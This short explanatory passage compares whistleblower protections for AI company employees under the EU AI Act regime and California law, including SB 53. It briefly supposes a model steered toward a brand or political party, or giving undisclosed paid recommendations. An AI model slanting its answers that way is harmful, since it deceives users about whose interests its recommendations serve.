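The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It prohibits retaliation and, under certain conditions, protects people who go to the press or who reveal trade secrets while reporting a violation. The AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through a dedicated channel since November 2025.

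American protection depends more on what the employee reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Steering a model towards a brand or a party is plainly not such a risk. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the authorities about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. That should cover reports of undisclosed paid recommendations, which are probably deceptive. It may not cover reports of a political slant that nobody paid for, because such a slant may well be legal. An employee who revealed one could be fired and sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.
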